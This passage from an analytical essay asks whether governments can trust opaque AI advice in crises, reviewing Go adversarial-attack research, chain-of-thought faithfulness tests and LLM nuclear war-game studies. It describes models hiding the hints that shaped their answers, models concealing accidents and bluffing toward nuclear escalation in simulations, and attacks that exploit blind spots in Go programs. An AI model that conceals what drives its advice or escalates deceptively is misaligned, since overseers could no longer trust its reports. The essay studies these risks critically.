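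This supports using AI under expert supervision in surgery or driving, where the expert knows what to do and similar cases recur. It gives less support to an opaque strategist, because the guarantee is only that the machine will do almost as well as its mentor. Commanders want such a system for plans they could not have found themselves, and they cannot act as mentors for plans they cannot assess. Similar cases may also need opposite responses in a crisis, since a false alarm can look almost exactly like a real attack.

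In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replaced the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The machine always gets 0 by abstaining, while by acting it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. If it acts at first without considering how unfamiliar the situation is, its expected loss can be infinite. With their method, the machine acts only in fairly familiar situations where the evidence so far does not show that acting is harmful, and its average shortfall from the best possible choices falls towards zero.

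Caution also has a limit in this model, because the machine has no safe way to learn where acting would help if every situation is very unfamiliar. It can avoid causing a disaster by always abstaining, but it may give up a gain of 1 each time and never find out whether it did. A system useful only in unprecedented crises would be in roughly this position.

### When doing nothing is also irreversible

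Doing nothing is often unsafe in war, although Liaw and Plaut assume it is always safe. The commander's dilemma is hard because a government that hesitates may permanently lose a city it could have evacuated or an ally it could have reinforced.

Even a small risk of this kind can outweigh the value of a careful inspection. In the original example, waiting for a perfect inspection was worth 7.95 and acting at once was worth 4.95. If the enemy might attack during the week of delay and cause a loss of 1,000, acting at once is better whenever the chance of an attack is more than about 0.3%, even though the inspection would catch every bad plan. The rule "never take an irreversible step on opaque advice" therefore doesn't help when both options are irreversible. The officials have to compare the risks, possibly without reliable figures for either.

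That comparison does not automatically favour the system. The claim that delay would be disastrous is itself a forecast and needs evidence. If it comes from the same opaque system, the officials would be using one unverified claim to justify not checking the system's recommendation. They could ask people who have not seen the recommendation to estimate how much harm a day's delay would do, and look for a smaller step that gains time, such as putting forces on alert or moving people out of the city. These steps have risks too, since an alert may alarm the other side.

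Governments can also make delay less dangerous before a crisis starts. If a country's missiles would survive a first strike, its leaders can wait to confirm that an attack is real before deciding whether to launch. The extra hours are more useful if someone can check whether the plan is sound, so a government that spends money on gaining time should also fund the development of plans that people can check.

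## Experiments on learning a machine's strategy and on trusting its explanations

Officers who studied a machine's plans in peacetime might understand them well enough to judge its advice in a crisis. Chess and Go programs are far stronger than any person, so researchers can use these games to test whether experts learn from a superhuman system in this way. A language model also produces written reasons for its advice, and other experiments test whether those reasons actually led to the advice.

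### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's chess network for ideas that people did not already have. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

When AlphaZero examines a position, it looks at many possible continuations and chooses one. Its network represents each position along the way as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for sets of weights, most of them zero, that gave a higher weighted sum of these numbers at every step of the chosen continuation than at the same step of the rejected ones. They treated each such set as a concept. One concept fits plans in which White breaks off an attack on a weakened king and regroups on the other side of the board.

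Some of these candidates were already familiar to people or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games well enough. Less than 2% survived both stages, so we cannot infer from the experiment how much of what AlphaZero has learned people could learn too.

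Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, about four per concept. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
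| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers in 52 to 24 in 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. For results this scattered, the usual calculation gives at least 0.32. The gain is still probably not luck, but it is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures.

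The cause of the gain is less clear. All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions before the second test, so there was no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and call the study a proof of concept.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Drawing the pawn forward weakens Black's king, which justifies what looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

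People can therefore learn something from examples even when nobody can state the general idea. This avoids a constraint in Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin's model of explanation, where everything has to be conveyed in words. But the pupils were among the best players alive, and they spent a long time on each puzzle.

### How professional Go changed

Go professionals have been learning from programs on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo choose a move in the same position and estimate the player's chance of winning after each of the two. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player scored 97 out of 100.

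The scores of professional Go players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first move outside those sequences scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, professionals were much better at innovating, and the gap was only 0.09 points.

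The players might just have memorized the programs' moves. To test this, Shin and colleagues looked only at the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though about 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, a situation that a player relying on memory would have found hardest.

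These results are good evidence that players learned something general, but weaker evidence of understanding, because KataGo scores the players. A player who has learned through practice to pick the moves KataGo rates highly will score well even without knowing why those moves are better.

The timing alone cannot show that the programs caused the improvement, since online play and training methods were changing too. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps separate these causes. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that younger professionals improved considerably more than older ones.

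Other measurements suggest a more gradual change. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI changed the mix of opening moves only modestly and briefly. This is compatible with the larger effect on quality, because the study focused on the first two moves and most of the learning may concern later ones. Beheim also describes a case of deference that predates the programs. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticized a popular eighth move, and professionals stopped playing it even though it had a respectable record of wins.

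Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "tension" in professional games, which is how far the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another. When tension is high, a single move can affect several parts of the board. Tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It started to rise in 2008, when programs were improving but still far from superhuman, and peaked between 2016 and 2019 before settling at a higher level than before. Because the rise began before AlphaGo existed, AlphaGo can have caused only part of it.

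Cerioli and colleagues also found that in evenly balanced positions people make more errors as the middle of the game goes on, whereas a mixed group of programs seems to keep its error rate low. Professionals now enter complicated positions more willingly than they used to, but they still handle them worse than the programs do. A general who learns from a machine to choose complicated campaigns, but not how to manage them, could end up worse off and may realize this too late.

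### The trap that KataGo did not see

KataGo, the judge in these studies, has a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to its network's output for any position, but not to the numbers inside the network. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

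The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

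One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, then used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By contrast, the Korean champion who won two of three games against KataGo in 2026 needed two extra stones himself.

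Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as an opponent and a teacher since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Ordinary games were unlikely to reveal it, because players who are trying to play well have no reason to build the strange positions the trap requires. KataGo's large record of games therefore gave almost no evidence of how it would do against an opponent who set out to reach those positions.

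The weakness has proved hard to repair. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08% of the program's training games from positions that contained the trap. The original adversary then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) looked for better defences, first testing later versions of KataGo that had practised more of these positions. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another beat the December 2023 version with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing.

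They then ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and the Go program trained against it. At a high level of search, the final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last of them still won 42% of games. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, that adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 positions, so the repeated training had some effect. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and a ring attack beat it too. They suspect that the cause is self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never have to learn about such positions.

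People have used the ring attack against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so asking those programs to check KataGo's advice would be a poor safeguard in these positions. A novice who knows about the trap would be a better safeguard, which counts against the view that a weaker judge should always defer to a stronger one.

### Did the stated reasons produce the answer?

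*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, suggests that learning from superhuman models has become easier because they can now explain their actions in English. That depends on whether the explanations accurately describe why the models acted as they did.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model's answer changes to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, because nothing else in the question changed. The researchers then read the model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. If the chain of thought is faithful, it should mention the hint, but the model may instead argue for C from chemistry or law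 as though the user had expressed no opinion.

Anthropic's researchers applied this method to two models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports and extends their results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a reader who takes detail as a sign of candour will often be wrong. In a further experiment, training rewarded models for reaching the hinted answer. The models came to use the hints more, but they mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

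Young's own study covered 12 models that anyone can download, some released in early 2026. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the hinted questions. In those cases, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

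The newer DeepSeek model's result is encouraging, but it doesn't settle how faithful the strongest commercial models are, because none of them was in the sample. The averages also obscure the cases that matter most to a commander. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the reasoning left it out about 46% of the time. If a general tells the staff's AI adviser which plan looks best, a well-argued recommendation of that plan may only reflect the general's own opinion.

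These percentages are less exact than they look, because someone has to decide whether a passage counts as mentioning the hint. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Small differences between models' rates are therefore weak evidence that the models behave differently.

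A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will usually not see the hint acknowledged. Young takes this gap as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most things.

An explanation that mentions a hint may still be unfaithful in other ways. A more direct test is to alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In experiments that Young describes, Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same, the later steps probably had little effect on it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so a good result on chemistry questions does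 not guarantee one on military advice.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Suppose a model recommends a blockade because of a remark by the general, but explains that the enemy has fuel for only 20 days. The staff can still check the fuel figure. But they may expect the advice to change if the enemy finds more fuel, when it would change only if the general's view did.

### How visible reasoning affects its readers

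Readers may also conclude from a chain of thought that the system understands the subject. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this can lead people to defer to the system. Their November paper is a conceptual argument that draws on other people's experiments and includes no new data on readers.

They attribute deference to two beliefs. The first is that the system can exercise judgment, which phrases such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering" encourage because they resemble a person thinking. This belief alone does not make people defer, since everyone knows thinking people whose advice they would never take. Readers defer when they also believe the system is more expert or more objective than they are. The two beliefs reinforce each other, because machines already have a reputation for precision and the prose adds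 an appearance of understanding.

Most of their evidence comes from medicine. In one study, many clinicians failed to notice that the explanations beside an AI system's output contradicted each other. When an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some of them said "the model must know something I don't". Other studies found that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. In a study of skin diagnosis, explanations made lay people more prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system says, whereas experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

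Most of these studies concern explanations in general, not chains of thought, so applying their findings to language models is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. In an unprecedented crisis, even an experienced general may be more like the lay person than the doctor.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. That seems too strong, since the staff would also lose the checkable claim about fuel. It might be better to have the model list the facts that must be true for the plan to work, and give the list to officers who have not seen the recommendation. Nobody could then mistake the list for a record of the model's reasoning.

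### What researchers can see inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to bypass a system's stated reasons by examining the network itself. They often use a *probe*, a simple program trained to detect from a network's internal numbers whether a concept is present, such as control of the centre of a chessboard. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts this way, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games.

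The method works less well on the parts of a network that seem to produce the better play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a chess network of grandmaster strength. The probes detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent something people have no name for instead, or they may still represent the human concepts, but in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

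Wang and colleagues studied KataGo's weakness by comparing the network's activity in two positions that differed only by the stone that completed the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply in the 26th. Training against the attack changed the same channels. These results give a clue to how KataGo goes wrong, but such work tends to come after a weakness is known. The researchers knew which positions to compare only because the adversary had already found this one.

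Researchers can establish less about the large language models that would advise a government. A probe can show that a network contains a given piece of information, and Young cites work suggesting that a model's internal activity can indicate whether its answer is correct when its stated reasoning does not. A warning light based on such a probe might be useful even to officers who understand nothing else about the system. But finding information in a network does not show that the model used it, and no set of probes amounts to a list of the means a model might choose. Lack and colleagues judged in late 2026 that nobody had conclusively shown that any kind of after-the-fact explanation reliably recovers the computation behind a particular output.

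The technique that worked on AlphaZero does not transfer easily either. It depends on comparing continuations that the program's search rates higher with those it rates lower, and a language model recommending an ultimatum normally provides no such ratings. Schut and colleagues suggest that the technique could extend to other systems but did not try it on any.

### Experiments that need an answer key

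Fixed rules and clear scores let researchers check results in the chess and Go experiments in a way that is not possible in war. The adversary learned the ring attack by playing, and it lost many thousands of games without harm before it started to win. A general staff has no comparable way to find the blind spots in a system that advises on real wars, although an enemy who stole a copy could search for them in simulation.

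In the hint tests, the experimenter has to know in advance which cue to look for. A model that drafts advice for a minister in a crisis may take in intelligence reports, old treaties, newspaper articles and the wording of the minister's request, and any of these might change its recommendation. Running the model again with the minister's preference removed from the request would show whether that preference changed the recommendation, but the deciding influence may be one that nobody thought to remove.

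## Experiments with AI and people in simulated crises

Because nuclear crises have no known correct answers, some researchers have put language models in charge of fictional countries and recorded what the models chose. Others have given people AI advice on a military task and counted how often they followed it when it was wrong.

### Early war games

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each nation chose from 27 possible actions, and all five models escalated early on, with no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that most of the models chose violent or nuclear escalation,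 but only rarely. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer game. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

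On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced a public signal and chose a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options described in words, and Payne gave each option a number that the models never saw. Complete surrender was −95, a return to the starting line 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and nuclear attack on cities 1,000. Any action at the nuclear level also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew when this had happened by accident.

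No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which happened 45 times (about 7% of choices). Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did, and opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression.

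Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns and others were open-ended. These are the results, leaving out the games that models played against themselves:

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33% under deadlines, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%. These rates come from few games. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least as large as either of these about 6% of the time, and the two results are not independent because both include the six games between Claude and GPT-5.2. The evidence that deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 played is stronger. In a typical open-ended game, its highest action was moving nuclear weapons forward (175), but in games with deadlines its median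 highest action was 900. It reached 450 or more in one of its six open-ended games (counting its game against itself twice) and in all eight of its games with deadlines.

Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it too cautious, and its opponents in games with a fixed number of turns made a similar mistake. Near the end of a 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but attacked with conventional forces only. Gemini concluded that it was bluffing and forecast another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. Both opponents were misled by GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour because it came from turns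 when GPT-5.2 still had time left.

Payne could not isolate the effect of the deadline, because the scenarios with deadlines also described higher stakes. The leaders read in one scenario that whichever side hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another that "all options must be considered" despite the nuclear taboo. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the deadline, the wording or both. This uncertainty makes it harder to decide whether to rely on the model, because a user would not know which feature of a real crisis might cause the same change.

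The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, which Payne uses to explain their choices. Each model wrote its assessment and forecast before choosing an action, and received that text again when it chose. It therefore could not have made up the assessment afterwards, but this does not show that the assessment led to the choice. Payne acknowledges that in open-ended games GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. Payne could test whether the forecast affects the choice by altering it, as Lanham and colleagues altered chains of thought.

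### What the 95% counts

Reports disagree about what the study's best-known figure, 95%, refers to. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* gave it as the share of games in which someone used nuclear weapons. The headline of King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied it to signalling, but the text quoted Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

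Payne writes in the paper that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, meaning they at least announced that nuclear weapons were under consideration. He also writes that 95% of games saw "tactical nuclear use", by which he means that at least one side took an action numbered 450 or higher. Each figure represents 20 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2's game against itself must be the exception for actions of 450 or higher, because it ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond signalling.

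But not every action above 450 uses a nuclear weapon. In the appendix's list of options, a threat to strike major cities is 850 and a final warning before a strategic strike is 950. A game in which one side made such a threat but nobody fired would therefore count as tactical use. Payne mentions three strategic threats that seem to have come before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came in three separate games and nobody in those games later used one, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. The true figure is probably between 81% and 95%, which is still very high.

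King's College London also stated that crossing the tactical threshold was less common than signalling. This is true if you count players instead of games. Nearly every player signalled, while 32 of 42 (76%) reached 450 or more.

A second figure also changed meaning in a similar way between the full study and the summary. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), the summary for general readers, reports that opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the full study, the 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including signals. For actions of 450 or more, the study gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. The correct figures make nuclear escalation look even less effective at making an opponent back down.

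### Did the game reward escalation?

Under the rules for winning in the appendices, the side that took the higher-numbered action each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a five-point lead ended the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had taken an action of 450 or more, so players had a reason to go that high.

Under these rules, a concession lost ground and gained nothing, so it is much less surprising that no player made one. A real president might rightly give up a province to avoid a nuclear war, but in this game that president would have fallen behind. Payne's game is close to Wiener's "nominal victory on points", except that nobody trained the models on it.

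The rules do not fully explain how the models behaved. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games even though this was making it lose, and Claude never chose all-out nuclear war under any conditions. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on people's ratings of its answers, which set a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

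In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describe three small games in which AI players controlled two nuclear powers in a border crisis. In the first, the players resolved the crisis without going to war. In the second, League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear weapons.

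League and Dawson therefore suspect that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the objective and the way players choose their moves.

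If they are right, Payne's results are weaker evidence about what the models are like, but this should not reassure governments very much. A government asks for advice because it has an objective, and it will usually state that objective in its request, so a model that is peaceful only until it is given an objective is not a safe adviser.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or tolerate a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in private meetings that no model learns from. This explanation is plausible and compatible with League and Dawson's, since an objective might lead a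 model to draw on those texts, but neither pair has tested it.

### What the games are good for

Panda and Reddie mainly object to the idea that games between AIs can teach us about human crises. They regard war games as a way to study human judgment under pressure, so a game without people produces data only about language models. This seems right as a warning against predicting human wars from such games. But someone deciding whether to rely on a language model needs data about language models, so for that person it is not much of an objection.

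In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay defends a more modest use of AI simulations. Keay runs hundreds of simulations of specific conflicts, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, to map possible paths rather than predict the actual one. In these simulations, leaders tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a campaign, not when their state is about to collapse. The strikes are usually limited, and stalemate is more common than victory. Keay notes that exercises with people led to similar conclusions about when leaders turn to nuclear weapons. However, the material Keay gave the model included findings from war games, which the model may partly be repeating, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

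Still, a game can be useful without being an accurate forecast. Proud Prophet, an American war game played by people in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Reading about GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines might likewise lead officials to ask how deadlines affect their own staff.

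League and Dawson warn that running a simulation many times does not replace checking its results against something outside the model. If the model is biased, repeated runs give a precise but wrong answer. They also found that a model playing Napoleonic France invaded Russia in 1812 in every game, whatever the state of the simulated world. A user who saw only one of those games might have taken the invasion for a strategic judgment, when the model was probably reproducing the historical record.

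### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's models played leaders, but a government is more likely to use a model for advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a role closer to an adviser's. Two experts in international relations wrote 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation. The models had to recommend one of five actions to a named country: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

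The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers. They recommended threatening or using them in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM). GPT-5.2 almost never advised a nuclear strike in this study, although it had reached 450 or more in every game with a deadline in Payne's study. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by only 4.2 percentage points. Alarming wording alone may therefore not explain its behaviour in Payne's game, but a single multiple-choice question differs from a long contest in too many ways to be sure.

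The models' inconsistency is more worrying for a user. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency does not guarantee good advice, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

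The models' advice varied by country. Averaged over all the models, nuclear recommendations made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different forces and doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. A model's behaviour in one area also did not reliably predict its behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

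Elbaum and Panter argue that users can manage these tendencies. They reran part of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to be harder to restrain than the larger ones. They cut the average escalation score by up to 48% by turning down the setting that controls how random the model's output is. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

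Their score measures only escalation, as they acknowledge, and not whether a nation achieved what it wanted, so a model that surrendered on the first day would score very well. The size of the effect is also a problem, because if a few dozen words can more than halve escalation, the ordinary wording of a staff officer's question may change the advice without the officer intending or noticing it.

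### How people respond to the advice

Whether bad advice does harm depends partly on who receives it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

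In an experiment with 9,000 people, those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. If officials follow the same pattern, a minister who has used a chatbot a few times may be more at risk of automation bias than one who has never used one. The experiment provides little evidence about experts, because only 25 participants answered its questions about AI knowledge correctly.

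Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the original sample who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by looking carefully, cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of the rounds where it was given, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

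The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. The public did hardly better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but it cannot show that West Point's training caused the remaining difference, and the researchers do not claim that it did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably much too high as a measure of distrust, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The public sample had 702 people with five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The reported percentages for the public are out of 1,592 rounds, so the researchers do not appear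 to have excluded those in which the person and the AI agreed. The experiment is good evidence that cadets are less easily misled than other people their age, but weak evidence about how often anyone rejects good advice.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is right if the label is accurate, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under both labels. The cadets had no way of knowing that, and officers who rely on a certificate may also be unable to tell whether it is accurate.

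Leaders making larger decisions may behave differently from cadets with seven seconds to identify an aircraft. In a Taiwan crisis exercise that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held in 2024, leaders slowed down to question the system. Their questions help if they reveal whether the advice is sound, but an explanation that misrepresents how the system reached its advice could leave leaders more confident without being better informed.

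### Why people trust too much and too little

The same person can show both over-trust and hesitation, because over-trust means accepting wrong advice and hesitation means rejecting right advice. Suppose a system gives an officer 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and the officer cannot tell which are which. If the officer follows 70% of them, they will on average accept 7 wrong ones and reject 27 right ones. A warning about automation bias might persuade the officer to follow only 40%, in which case they would on average accept 4 wrong ones and reject 54 right ones.

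General advice to be more sceptical leads an officer to accept fewer bad recommendations but reject more good ones, and general advice to be more trusting does the reverse. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, the officer needs a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. People in the aircraft test could look at the wings again, but a commander can check only parts of an opaque campaign plan.

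How much people rely on an AI system also depends on the circumstances. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer may therefore stop checking a system after years of sound routine advice, then start doubting it in a crisis, when they have had little practice in finding its mistakes.

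## What real cases show, from unreadable proofs to military errors

A machine's work is easiest to check in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems proved several famous results, and mathematicians confirmed one of the proofs within a day even though nobody understood it. Military staff have no comparable way to check an intelligence report or a list of targets. In the war with Iran that year, US officials caught one false report just before acting on it, and US missiles hit a school that a database still listed as a military site.

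### A proof nobody has read

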